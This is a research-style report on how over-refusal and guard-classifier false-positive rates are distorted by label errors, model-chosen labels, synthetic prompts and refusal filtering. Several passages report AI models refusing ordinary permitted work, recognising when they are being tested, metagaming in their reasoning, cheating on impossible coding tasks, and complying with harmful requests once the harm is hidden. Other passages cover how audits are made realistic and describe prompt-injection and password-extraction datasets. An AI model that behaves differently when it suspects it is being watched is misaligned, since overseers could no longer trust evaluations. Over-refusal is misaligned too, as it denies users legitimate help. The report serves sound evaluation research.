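The annotators checked 100 of the 320 items and found none harmful. At 95% confidence, up to seven of the other 220 could still be harmful. LlamaGuard3 refused about 11 of the 320, so as many as seven of those refusals could in principle be correct. The annotators were also rating their own team's work, although blind rating reduces that concern.

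### Mistakes and real disagreements

Some labels are wrong. *GLiGuard* (2026), which describes a guard classifier, reports a manual inspection of the classifier's errors on five benchmarks. Some were real mistakes, such as flagging a figurative use of "burn it down". But a substantial share came from ambiguous or arguably incorrect labels, including "safe" labels on prompts about covert poisoning and planned theft.

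Dobrovolskyi (2026), in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, measured a similar problem. Two reviewers relabelled 200 documents from a synthetic benchmark and a set of public data, without seeing the original labels or the model's output. The model had disagreed with the original label on 25 of them, and the reviewers judged the label wrong in 15 of those cases. The labels cover seven kinds of document, from medical records to malicious code, so this isn't an error rate for harmless items alone. Still, it shows that most of a good classifier's apparent errors can be errors in the benchmark.

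Better checking won't settle every case. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had DeepSeek-V3 write eleven versions of each of 5,692 prompts, ranging from completely benign (0.0) to unambiguously harmful (1.0). One hundred people then rated 150 of the results. The level that the generator aimed for had a correlation of 0.59 with the human ratings, so an instruction to write something harmless is fairly weak evidence that people will see it that way. (Nearly two thirds of the 150 prompts had levels between 0.4 and 0.6, and a wider spread would probably have raised the correlation.)

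Raters disagreed most about prompts at levels 0.4 to 0.8. One of these prompts was a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. Raters with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher harm ratings, and more educated raters tended to give lower ones. These traits explained only about 2% of the variance, while features of the prompts explained 27%. Changing the annotators would therefore shift the average label only slightly, but it could still change the label of a borderline prompt.

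Policies also differ, which has a large effect on scores. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model that sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. Benchmarks use only two labels, so the report gives each F1 score, which combines precision and TPR, twice, counting "controversial" first as unsafe and then as safe. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the largest model scored 68.9 when controversial prompts counted as unsafe and 82.8 when they counted as safe. On the Aegis benchmark, the same change lowered its score from 91.4 to 76.0.

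The model did not change between those scores. The report suggests that some benchmarks allow a borderline prompt, assuming the model will answer it safely, while others require it to be blocked. Flagging the prompt is a false positive under the first policy but correct under the second, so an FPR on borderline prompts means little unless the policy is also stated.

### When models supply the labels

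If the system under test also decides which items are harmless, its false positive rate is zero by construction, because every item it would flag is excluded from the negatives. Putting it on a panel with other models weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. For example, if three models each independently flag a random half of a set of contested prompts with no right answer, a majority vote labels half the prompts harmless. On these, a model outside the panel that also flags at random has an apparent false positive rate of 50%, but a panel member's is only 25%, because its own vote helped to choose them.

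All three of OR-Bench's moderator models also appear in its rankings. Cui and colleagues accept that this may introduce some bias, but argue that a model's ability to judge prompts is distinct from its tendency to refuse them. Their results offer some support. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 88.0% of the hard subset, so being a moderator didn't guarantee a good score.

Cui and colleagues' treatment of Claude 3 Opus, which they had rejected as a moderator, is harder to defend. Claude refused 91.0% of the hard subset, and they cite its strictness as a judge to support the finding that it over-refuses. But both the refusals and the strictness could arise because Claude's threshold for harm differed from the panel's. That difference can't show that Claude was wrong unless there is independent reason to think the panel was right.

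Cui and colleagues do compare the panel with people, but the comparison is circular in the same way. Three paid workers, one of the paper's authors and the panel each labelled the 100 trial prompts, and the majority of those five votes counted as the truth. The panel matched it on 93% of prompts and the workers on 71–78%, so Cui and colleagues conclude that models do this job better than human raters. However, whenever the panel and the author agreed, they needed only one of the three workers to form a majority. The workers' agreement with one another was only 43%, so at least one of them usually sided with the panel and the author.

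Models did much worse in the ORFuzz study, where the reference labels came only from human volunteers. GPT-4o's toxicity labels had an F1 of 0.63 against the volunteers' majority vote. A judge that Zhang and colleagues trained on the volunteers' answers reached 0.86. That figure is probably too high, because each query appears five times in the data, each time with a different model's reply, and the random split put copies of the same query in both the training and test sets.

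A model that both writes and judges items has the same blind spots in both roles, and models from the same family may share them. Choi and colleagues' guard model runs on Qwen3-8B, and a larger Qwen3 model wrote its benign test items. If both models mistook a harmful item for a benign one, the guard's error would be scored as correct. The human ratings are the main protection against this.

In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a Llama judge and a Qwen judge agreed closely on which replies were over-refusals, with a kappa of 0.847, but their measurements of harmful compliance correlated at only 0.356. Recognising a refusal is easier than deciding what is harmful. Two judges can therefore agree almost perfectly on an over-refusal rate even when the prompts labelled harmless are actually harmful.

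### Reporting contested items separately

Developers can put ambiguous items in a separate class. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports 100 ambiguous prompts separately from its harmful and benign ones. A benchmark of negatives could likewise report one flag rate for items that nearly everyone considers harmless and another for contested items, without counting flags on the contested items as right or wrong.

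Suppose annotators agree that 680 of 1,000 intended negatives are harmless and disagree about the other 320. A detector flags 7 of the agreed items and 96 of the contested ones. Its false positive rate is 1.0% on the agreed items alone and 10.3% if all the contested items also count as harmless. Publishing both rates, along with the 30% flag rate on contested items, lets readers use the figure that fits their own policy on what counts as harmless.

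A third class can hide embarrassing errors, so developers should fix its boundaries before they run the system. How items enter the class also matters. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label marks items on which models trained to be stricter and models trained to be more lenient give conflicting verdicts. These items are near the boundary for Qwen models, but they may not be the ones people argue about. The 100 ambiguous prompts in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* include sensitive research questions, but also maths questions and truncated messages, which are unclear for different reasons.

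Human votes on each item avoid both problems but take time to collect. The ORFuzz volunteers spent an average of eight hours each on their survey. A deployed detector still has to flag a contested message or let it pass, so although the developer can leave the label open in a benchmark, they have to choose a policy before setting the detector's threshold.

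## How far synthetic prompts resemble real ones, and whether models notice

A correctly labelled negative can still be a prompt no user would send. Choi and colleagues' annotators judged each HarmBench counterpart they read to be a plausible request. But they judged the requests one at a time, and a set of individually plausible requests can be more polite, longer or tidier overall than real traffic. If a detector reacts to any of these qualities, its false positive rate on the set will differ from its rate on real traffic.

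### Training a classifier to tell them apart

A classifier two-sample test checks whether two collections of text differ. A researcher labels one collection "real" and the other "synthetic", trains a classifier on part of each, and measures how accurately it labels the remaining items. With equal numbers from both collections, guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy well above 50% means the collections differ in some way the classifier could learn.

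The accuracy a classifier needs to show that synthetic and real prompts differ depends on the number of held-out prompts, n. Random guessing averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, which is 5 percentage points for 100 prompts and 1.1 points for 2,000. An accuracy of 53% is therefore little evidence of a difference with 100 prompts but good evidence with 2,000. An accuracy of 50% is weaker evidence that the two sources are the same, because a better classifier, or one that uses other features, might still separate them.

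The largest recent application concerns simulated users, which are language models that play the user's part in a conversation. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 of them against 10,000 real WildChat conversations, half about coding and half about writing. Each simulator received a real user's goal and held a new conversation with an assistant model. Another model then described how the user behaved in each conversation, including how they made requests, gave background and reacted to answers. The researchers converted these descriptions into embeddings and trained a linear classifier on 80% of them.

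On the remaining 20%, the classifier distinguished real users from simulated ones with 90.9% to 99.6% accuracy, depending on the simulator and the task. For the 22 simulators that were ordinary models with a prompt, the range was 94.7% to 99.6%. The lowest accuracy, 90.9%, was for UserLM-8b, a small model that its developers had trained on WildChat to write users' messages, so its training data may have included some of the test conversations.

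The simulators had the real users' goals, so a difference in topic is unlikely to explain much of this. The way users phrase their messages explains more. On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced users who reject a solution or ask for an alternative, but it rarely produced the terse messages and blunt orders that real users often send, and it added thanks, greetings and farewells.

These accuracies are for whole conversations, whereas a negative that consists of one prompt has no farewell to show that it is synthetic. The real users also talked to ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024, while the simulated users talked to a Qwen3.5 model, so some of the difference in users' behaviour could be a reaction to different answers.

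The size of the gap also depends on which features the researchers keep. Mehri and colleagues measured it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and rises as they overlap less. For GPT-5.4 on coding, the divergence was 0.248 with the descriptions of behaviour but only 0.054 with embeddings of the raw conversations. They consider the lower figure misleading because conversations with the same goal share so much vocabulary. That reasoning makes sense for building a simulator, but a detector reads the raw text, and neither figure shows which differences it will react to.

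Switching to another generator may not help much. Simulators diverged from each other by less than 0.10 in nearly a third of pairwise comparisons, while the simulator closest to real users on coding diverged from them by 0.246. If a detector has the same false positive rate on two benchmarks built with different generators, the reason may be that the generators write alike. Mixing generators helps a little. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each coding conversation lowered the divergence from real users to 0.226, compared with 0.028 between two sets of real users.

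### Shorter, blunter and less complete

These differences may arise because chat models, trained as assistants, keep an assistant's habits when they write as users. In Mehri and colleagues' preliminary test on writing tasks, a small Qwen model resembled real users more before its assistant training than after.

In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) hid the last user message in each of 1,000 WildChat conversations and had GPT-5 reconstruct it from the earlier turns. GPT-5 Mini then scored the real and reconstructed messages from 1 to 5 on brevity, informality and information pacing, with higher pacing scores for messages that left details for later. Over 998 usable pairs, the average "user-likeness" was 4.07 for real messages and 2.94 for reconstructed ones. The gap was widest for pacing, at 1.56 points.

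User-likeness here means only those three qualities, so a long, formal letter pasted in by a real user scores low, and a model-written "fix this pls" could score high. The real message scored higher in 63.2% of pairs, tied in 24.9% and scored lower in 11.8%. Picking the higher-scoring message, and guessing on ties, would identify the real one about 76% of the time. This is well above chance but well below the accuracy of the classifier for simulated users, which was trained on thousands of labelled examples and used a much fuller description of each conversation.

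Attempts to make synthetic messages more user-like can also overshoot. Jeong and colleagues found a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to the user's role, and steered the model along it as it wrote. This made its messages shorter and more casual, but when the model played a struggling maths student, strong steering raised the share of messages expressing doubt from 39.4% to 57.2%, compared with 33.7% of real messages. A benchmark designer who asks a generator for typos and slang could likewise get more of both than real users produce.

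### What people can tell

People find good synthetic prompts much harder to spot. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026), three annotators read 120 sets of three political prompts and ranked the prompts in each set by how likely a real person was to have typed them. The prompts in a set shared a topic, purpose and political stance, but came from different sources: one from real chat logs, one written by Claude Opus 4.8 and one made by inserting a topic into a fixed template. Real prompts took 39.2% of first places, model-written prompts 36.1% and templated prompts 24.7%.

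This result is compatible with a classifier that is right 95% of the time. The annotators saw three prompts at a time and had no labelled examples, while the classifier learned from 8,000 labelled conversations. Sets of prompts can also differ in ways that can't be seen in any single prompt. For example, if a fifth of real prompts are under five words long and none of the synthetic ones are, each synthetic prompt may still look natural.

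The generator, Opus 4.8, also had good material to work from, with detailed instructions and 20 real prompts per topic as examples. OR-Bench's generator started from harmful requests that it had invented itself, so the result for Opus 4.8's prompts can't be assumed to hold for benchmarks built like OR-Bench.

The near-tie among three annotators does not prove that the prompts are equally realistic. The annotators agreed only weakly on the rankings, with a Kendall's W of 0.21, where 1 is full agreement. With 360 rankings, sampling error could hide a true lead of ten points for real prompts. Three language models ranked the same sets and agreed much more closely (0.65). They gave 45.0% of first places to the model-written prompts, 39.5% to the real ones and 15.5% to the templated ones. Models therefore recognise templated prompts more easily than people do, which a designer who checks realism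 only with human readers may miss.

### What separability proves about the false-positive rate

Let P be the distribution of real harmless messages and Q the distribution of synthetic negatives. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any one set of texts, A:

TV = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

The total variation distance (TV) between the distribution of real messages, P, and the distribution of synthetic ones, Q, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If F is the set of texts a detector flags, the detector's false positive rate is P(F) on real messages and Q(F) on synthetic ones, so the two rates can differ by at most TV.

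The texts that a two-sample classifier labels "synthetic" are another such set, S. With equal numbers from each source, its accuracy is

a = ½ × Q(S) + ½ × (1 − P(S))

Rearranging gives Q(S) − P(S) = 2a − 1, so TV is at least 2a − 1. An accuracy of 95% means TV is at least 0.90. For the simulated users, the lower bound ranges from 0.82 to 0.99. It also applies to the conversations themselves, because describing a conversation can't create a difference that wasn't there.

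A total variation distance of 0.90 between synthetic and real negatives allows a detector's false positive rates on them to differ by up to 90 percentage points, but it doesn't show that they differ. If every synthetic negative ended with a full stop and no real message did, a classifier could separate them perfectly. But if the two sources were otherwise alike, a detector that ignores punctuation would have the same false positive rate on both.

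Real and synthetic prompts can differ enough to distort a small false positive rate (FPR) even when a classifier can barely tell them apart. An accuracy of 51% puts the total variation distance (TV) at 0.02 or more, and TV could be far higher if the classifier missed something. Even a tiny TV can have a large effect on a small FPR. For example, suppose 1% of real harmless messages contain pasted server logs, which a detector always flags, and the synthetic set has none. If the sources are otherwise identical, the best possible classifier is right only 50.5% of the time. But the detector's FPR is about one percentage point higher on the real messages, which is ten times an FPR of 0.1%.

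To guarantee that two FPRs are within 0.1 points of each other, a developer would have to know that no classifier can tell synthetic prompts from real ones with more than 50.05% accuracy. Just measuring one classifier's accuracy to within 0.05 points takes nearly four million held-out items. The two-sample test is good for showing that a synthetic set differs from real traffic, and how, but it can't certify a low FPR.

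Differences between the sources, such as in tone, length or spelling, matter here only if they affect the detector's scores. A developer can therefore run the detector on both sources and compare the share of harmless items that score above each threshold. The largest gap between those shares is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is never greater than the total variation (TV) distance between the sources. The comparison is hardest at high scores, where developers usually set the threshold, because few harmless items score that high.

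Chalkidis' second experiment shows that prompts can look artificial without changing the result. It measured the political lean of GPT-5.4 mini's answers on a scale from −2 to 2, using templated and model-written prompts. For neutral requests for information about climate change, the average lean was −1.63 with templated prompts and −0.39 with model-written ones. For neutral requests about immigration, it was 0.00 and −0.02. Both topics used the same templates, but the climate prompts asked about "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which apparently led the model to treat the problem as severe. The artificial wording distorted the result only where it carried a political stance, which is what the experiment measured.

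### The tested model as the judge of realism

A language model can also notice that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and may then respond differently than it would to a user. When testing models, researchers therefore often ask a model whether an interaction looks real.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI examined whether GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use. GPT-5.2 wrote the replies in live ChatGPT traffic with personal details removed, in replayed traffic, and in six traditional tests or groups of tests. To replay traffic, they kept a real conversation up to a user's message and had the model write the next reply again, a method they developed to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. Separate GPT-5.2 calls judged whether each interaction was a test. Other monitors searched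 the model's reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will check or grade the work.

| Measure | Live traffic | Replayed traffic | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% | 98.89–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.20–26.80% | 0% |
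| Metagaming in reasoning | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87–76.03% | 0.84–29.06% |

The replayed conversations pass as real because their user messages are real. The judge recognized traditional tests mostly by their format, and its reasoning included references to exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called solution.py. When the judge mistook live traffic for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

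The six consisted of maths problems, coding tasks, difficult technical questions, and scenarios that tempt a model to scheme or cheat. None was a set of harmless prompts for measuring over-refusal, so the 99% is not an estimate for XSTest or OR-Bench, whose one-sentence questions don't look like exams. Those two benchmarks may have other giveaways, such as unusually many questions about killing things that aren't alive, but a model that sees one prompt at a time can't notice a pattern across the set.

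The rows of the table also measure different things. When asked, GPT-5.2 recognised nearly every capability test item as a test, but it never mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning. A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether a task is a test while working on it, or may consider this without writing it down.

For this reason, *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) treats the answer to a direct question as an upper limit on awareness. The benchmark has 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. A judge model answers up to five either-or questions about each transcript, and the transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test. Twelve judge models reached an AUROC (the chance that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one) of 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. The newest model did best within each of the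 three commercial families.

How realistic these judges find a set of prompts depends partly on which model answered them. When six models each produced the assistant's side of real coding sessions, the choice of model explained 11.25% of the variation in the judges' scores. All the judges found Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the most like real use, mainly because of the style of the replies rather than the tasks users had set. Williams and colleagues avoided this problem by using GPT-5.2 throughout.

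### Realistic surroundings and suspicious tasks

A test can look artificial because of its surroundings or because of what it asks. Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute separated the two in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). They used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model, the auditor, invents a scenario, plays the user and makes up the results of the tested model's actions. To make the simulation more convincing, they copied the tools and instructions of Claude Code, a coding agent. They then summarised tasks that institute staff had given to Claude Code and ran them again in the simulation.

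Models that saw a real session and a simulated one side by side could hardly tell which was the test. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. But when the same simulation included an opportunity to sabotage AI safety research, models recognised it as a test much more reliably. Their reasoning often cited the high stakes, a clue that remained after more realistic surroundings had removed most of the clues in the setting itself.

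Hard negatives have the second kind of clue by design, because they resemble harmful requests. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) shows how strongly this clue can affect a judge model. The paper uses the realism win rate, which is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test transcript over a real one as more realistic. A perfect imitation would score about 50%. When the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared real transcripts with one another, it found harmful WildChat conversations the least realistic, even though they came from real users.

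A low realism score for a hard negative may therefore mean only that its subject is alarming. A fair comparison would use real harmless requests on equally alarming subjects rather than a random sample of traffic. If a model is as suspicious of a real pharmacology student's question about lethal doses as it is of the synthetic version, that suspicion doesn't make the benchmark unrepresentative. Souly and colleagues make the same point about their own scenarios, arguing that when test tasks match deployment tasks, the suspicion will arise in both.

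The material surrounding a prompt is easier to make realistic. In the main experiment by Kissane and colleagues, the Petri auditor set debugging tasks with a test that no honest solution could pass, to see whether the model would cheat. Over 50 audits with invented materials, the realism win rate averaged 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% with system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from real deployments. The comparison set was only 25 sessions from one researcher's own use of Claude Code. Similar efforts to improve ordinary chat audits failed, which is discouraging for over-refusal tests because most of them are chat prompts that don't involve a codebase.

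Newer models are harder to fool with synthetic prompts. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the auditor draft each of its actions several times. A copy of the tested model criticised the drafts and picked the one that looked most like real use.

| Tested model | Realism win rate, ordinary audit | After criticism and redrafting |
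|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

As the audits became more realistic, they also drifted from the scenarios the auditor was told to create. The drift was worst with GPT-5.5. Its criticism addressed the purpose of the test only about 9% of the time, against 49% for Opus 4.8. A designer who polishes hard negatives in this way could end up with realistic questions that no longer resemble harmful ones, and the refusal rate would then fall because the test had become easier.

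### Whether recognition changes refusals

A model that suspects a safety test may refuse more harmless prompts because it takes borderline questions for bait. It could also refuse fewer, if training on public sets such as XSTest has taught it that it is expected to answer. Or it may comply because it infers that nothing real depends on the answer, as Li and colleagues suggest can happen when models misbehave in simulations.

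If a model suspects a test on a share r of prompts, its overall refusal rate is

r × (refusal rate when suspicious) + (1 − r) × (refusal rate when not suspicious)

Suppose a model refuses 5% of some type of harmless request when it suspects a test and 2% otherwise. If it suspects a test on 99% of benchmark prompts and 5% of live ones, its refusal rate is 4.97% on the benchmark and 2.15% in live traffic. If suspicion instead lowers refusals from 5% to 2%, the rates are 2.03% and 4.85%. These are extreme cases because they assume that the model suspects a test as often while handling ordinary prompts as it does when asked whether it is being tested. If it rarely considers the question unprompted, the benchmark and live rates will be much closer.

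The problem doesn't arise for a guard classifier with fixed weights that only scores text. It may respond to artifacts in synthetic prompts, but it has no separate behavior for tests. A general-purpose language model prompted to act as a detector could have one. Probes are an intermediate case because a probe's own weights are fixed, but it reads the activations of a model that may have recognized it was being tested. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered evaluation awareness from the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, so a probe trained to detect harm could in principle pick up some of that signal.

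Evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed and comes mostly from tests of misconduct. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered models' safety-related behaviour by strengthening or removing activations linked to awareness of being tested. But when Kissane and colleagues made their audits more realistic, Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often as before, and the older Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more, with wide error bars.

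Ahlqvist and colleagues did find that Sonnet 4.6 complied with harmful requests in the more realistic audits but refused in the ordinary versions of the same scenarios. However, the ordinary audits stated the harm openly, while the realistic ones hid it in routine work or introduced it gradually. The model may have complied because the harm was harder to see, whether or not it suspected a test.

Studies that use more innocent requests have the same difficulty. GPT-5.4 mini refused 5% of Chalkidis' templated political prompts and 2% of the model-written ones. Models recognised the templated prompts as artificial more easily, but those prompts were also more leading, and Chalkidis prefers that explanation for the difference. Souly and colleagues found that Claude models sometimes refused general research tasks such as improving a model's maths performance. In some cases the auditor had caused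 the refusal by rewriting the task, for instance into one about training models to solve pupils' homework. Such refusals also occurred outside the tests, as when Sonnet 4.5 refused to help one of the institute's researchers format text that described the test scenarios.

None of these studies isolates how recognizing a test affects refusals of harmless prompts. To do so, researchers could present real users' harmless requests both in their original conversations and as numbered items in an exam-like list, then compare the refusal rates. With open models, they could instead suppress the activations linked to awareness of being tested, without changing the prompt. Reliably detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 2% to 3% would take about 3,800 requests in each condition if the conditions used different requests, and probably fewer if every request appeared in both.

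## How generation and filtering distort the false-positive rate

Even realistic, correctly labelled negatives can give a misleading false-positive rate (FPR), depending on how the developer obtained and selected them. The table lists the main distortions and how each usually changes the measured FPR relative to the rate on users' harmless messages. Harmful items left among the negatives also raise the measured FPR, as calculated in the discussion of wrong labels.

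| Distortion | Usual effect on the FPR | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless test and training items share a source | Lower | The detector can recognise the source |
| Keeping only prompts that reference models refused | Higher, especially for the reference models | The filter collects those models' errors |
| Searching for prompts that a model refuses | Higher | The search stops at errors |
| Dropping ambiguous items | Lower | Borderline items cause many false alarms |
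| Too many alarming words | Higher, if the detector reacts to words | Harmless traffic contains fewer of them |
| Narrow topics | Higher or lower | Error rates vary by topic |
| Tidy, uniform wording | Probably lower | Odd formats and messy text are missing |
| Generator related to the tested model | Probably lower for that model | The two share habits and blind spots |
| Training on the generator that writes the test | Lower | The test items are familiar |

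One benchmark can have several of these problems at once. A set filtered for refusals will overstate the FPR of most models, but it may understate the FPR of a model trained on the same generator's output.

### Learning the source instead of the harm

Developers often take harmless and harmful training examples from different sources. *SafeThinker* (2026) trained its classifier on 6,000 harmless items from two collections of human-written instructions and conversations, and 4,950 harmful items from a third dataset. Because no dataset supplied both kinds, a classifier can predict the label from any feature that identifies the dataset, such as a typical length or opening phrase, and learn little about harm.

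Whether the shortcut shows up in the FPR depends on where the test negatives come from. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) trained its classifiers on 13,000 harmful prompts from one collection and 13,000 harmless ones from AlpacaEval. The harmful test prompts came from three new collections, but all 2,000 harmless test prompts came from AlpacaEval again. A classifier that had only learned to recognise AlpacaEval prompts would therefore get a very low FPR.

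Probes pick up such differences very easily. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained probes on 4,096-dimensional activations from 48 prompts, half of them politically sensitive. The probes separated the two halves perfectly, but similar probes also separated food from technology perfectly and even fitted randomly shuffled labels without error. Only testing on prompts left out of training distinguished these cases. Accuracy on shuffled labels fell to about 50%, while probes trained on five sensitive topics could usually recognise the sixth.

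*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) examines how much data to leave out. Fomin combined 18 datasets totaling about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The attacks included requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and instructions hidden in emails or tool output. After Fomin merged one small dataset into another, six of the remaining 17 contained only attacks, five only harmless text, and six both. The main detector was a linear probe on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

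Fomin tested an attack classifier in two ways. Ordinary cross-validation shuffles all the samples, trains on four fifths and tests on the rest, so every dataset appears in both the training and test sets. Leave-one-dataset-out testing tests on each dataset in turn after training on all the others. The AUC (the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless sample) was 0.996 with cross-validation and 0.912 with leave-one-dataset-out testing. Across four language models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

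The datasets were also easy to tell apart. A second classifier named the dataset a sample came from with 96.6% accuracy, against 5.6% for guessing. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. To find out which features depended on particular datasets, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full detector, w, with its weight when dataset i was missing, w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾:

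retention = the minimum over i of w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ ÷ w

A feature that keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out has a retention near 1. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that rule, shortcuts made up 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama 3.1 8B and 44% for Gemma 3 27B. The Llama figure depends heavily on the cut-off, falling to 14% at 0.3 and rising to 56% at 0.7.

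Seven standard remedies failed to close the gap. They included reweighting the samples, training the detector against an adversary that predicts the dataset, and deleting the directions in the activations that best predict the dataset. The remedies changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Deleting the directions that predict the dataset did more damage than deleting random ones, which suggests that information about source and information about harm partly overlap.

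Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Deleting the 14 shortcut features found in Llama changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated for them. Some of the gap may exist because an unfamiliar dataset contains unfamiliar attacks.

Most of these results are weak evidence about false positives. The AUC combines both classes, and several of the largest drops in accuracy came from missed attacks. On Mosscap, a dataset that contains only attempts to extract a password, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 79.4% when the dataset was left out of training. Two other datasets with large drops contain both classes, so their accuracy doesn't show which kind of error increased. The clearest evidence about harmless text comes from the Enron corpus, a collection of company emails. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of Enron test emails when it had trained on others from the corpus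 and 17.4% when it had trained on none, though the two figures come from different samples of the corpus.

The other harmless datasets had lower rates when Fomin left them out:

| Harmless dataset left out of training | FPR |
|---|---|
| Enron emails | 17.4% |
| 10k Prompts | 7.6% |
| SoftAge | 4.9% |
| OpenOrca | 2.0% |
| Dolly | 0.4% |
| All five, pooled | 6.8% |

Enron supplies about a quarter of these samples but more than 60% of the false positives. Excluding this one dataset would halve the pooled rate to 3.4%.

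Enron's FPR is probably high because most of the emails left in the training data carried attacks. One of the other datasets consists entirely of emails with hidden instructions, and another, which is 95% malicious, includes many more. A probe could have learned from these to treat an email as a sign of an attack. If so, a shortcut that lowers the FPR on a familiar source can raise it on a new one. The FPR on synthetic negatives could rise for the same reason if the detector's harmful training examples came from the same generator and its harmless ones came from people.

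The low false-positive rates for the instruction datasets may be underestimates. Fomin found that 10.5% of samples, all of them harmless, had exact duplicates in another dataset, so leaving out one dataset still left copies of some of its prompts in training. Leaving out all five harmless datasets together raised the false-positive rate by another 3.7 points.

The study shows that a detector's FPR can depend heavily on whether the detector was trained on text from the same source. A generator is also a source, so the FPR on synthetic negatives could depend on whether the detector was trained on that generator's output. The study wasn't designed to compare synthetic text with human text, since the Enron emails are real and people wrote the Dolly prompts.

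### Keeping the prompts that models refuse

Suppose that a generator writes 10,000 harmless prompts, and that models of a certain kind refuse each of 9,500 prompts with 1% probability and each of the other 500 with 60% probability. Such a model refuses about 95 prompts from the first group and 300 from the second, so its false-positive rate on the whole pool is about 4%.

Suppose the designer keeps only the prompts that two reference models both refused. If each model refuses independently at these rates, both will refuse about 1 of the 9,500 easy prompts (9,500 × 0.01²) and 180 of the 500 hard ones (500 × 0.6²). A third model with the same rates will refuse about 60% of the surviving 181, so filtering raises its measured false-positive rate from 4% to 60% without any change in its behaviour.

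More generally, let p be the chance that a model of this kind refuses a given prompt, and let E be the average over the pool. If the designer keeps the prompts that k reference models all refused, the expected rate for another such model is

E[pᵏ⁺¹] ÷ E[pᵏ]

In the example, the third model's false-positive rate is 4% with no filter, 46% with one reference model and 60% with two. The filter raises the rate whenever some prompts are harder than others. It also discards most of the refusals it was meant to find. The third model refuses about 395 prompts in the whole pool, but the filter removes nearly three quarters of them because at least one reference model happened to answer them.

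The reference models do even worse. If models answer a given prompt the same way every time, both reference models refuse all 181 prompts, a false-positive rate of 100%, while the equally cautious third model has a rate of 60%. The filter selects prompts partly for the reference models' individual quirks and partly for difficulty that all the models share, and only the shared difficulty affects a later model. If the later model is a new release, the 40-point difference looks like an improvement over the reference models.

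A filtered set can also miss new errors. A later model might handle the old hard prompts well but refuse a different 500 prompts 60% of the time. Its false-positive rate would still be 4% on the pool but only about 1% on the filtered set.

OR-Bench lets us compare a filtered set with the pool it came from. Cui and colleagues tested many of the same models on all 80,000 prompts and on the hard subset, which contains prompts that at least three large models had refused. They name six models as examples of those used in the filter.

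| Model | Named as a filter model | Refusals, all 80,000 prompts | Refusals, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | No | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | No | 16.5% | 87.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | No | 14.9% | 91.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | Yes | 13.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Yes | 9.0% | 91.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | Yes | 2.2% | 37.7% |
| Mistral Large | No | 1.4% | 9.7% |

On the full set, the early GPT-3.5 Turbo refused almost four times as often as Claude 3 Opus. On the hard subset, Claude refused far more often. The three Llama 2 models also change places: the 70B model refused least often on the full set and most often on the hard subset, and it is the only one of the three that Cui and colleagues name as part of the filter. They suggest that the way they built the subset may explain this reversal. (They detected refusals by keyword on the full set and with GPT-4 on the subset,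 but on samples the two methods differed by less than six points.)

If the six named models were the whole panel, their average refusal rate on the hard subset had to be at least 50%, because at least three of the six had refused each prompt. It was 62%. The five that also have results for the full set averaged about 6% on it. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the subset amplifies refusal rates and recommend the full set as a better guide to normal use. But the full set isn't a sample of normal use, because a generator wrote its prompts to provoke refusals.

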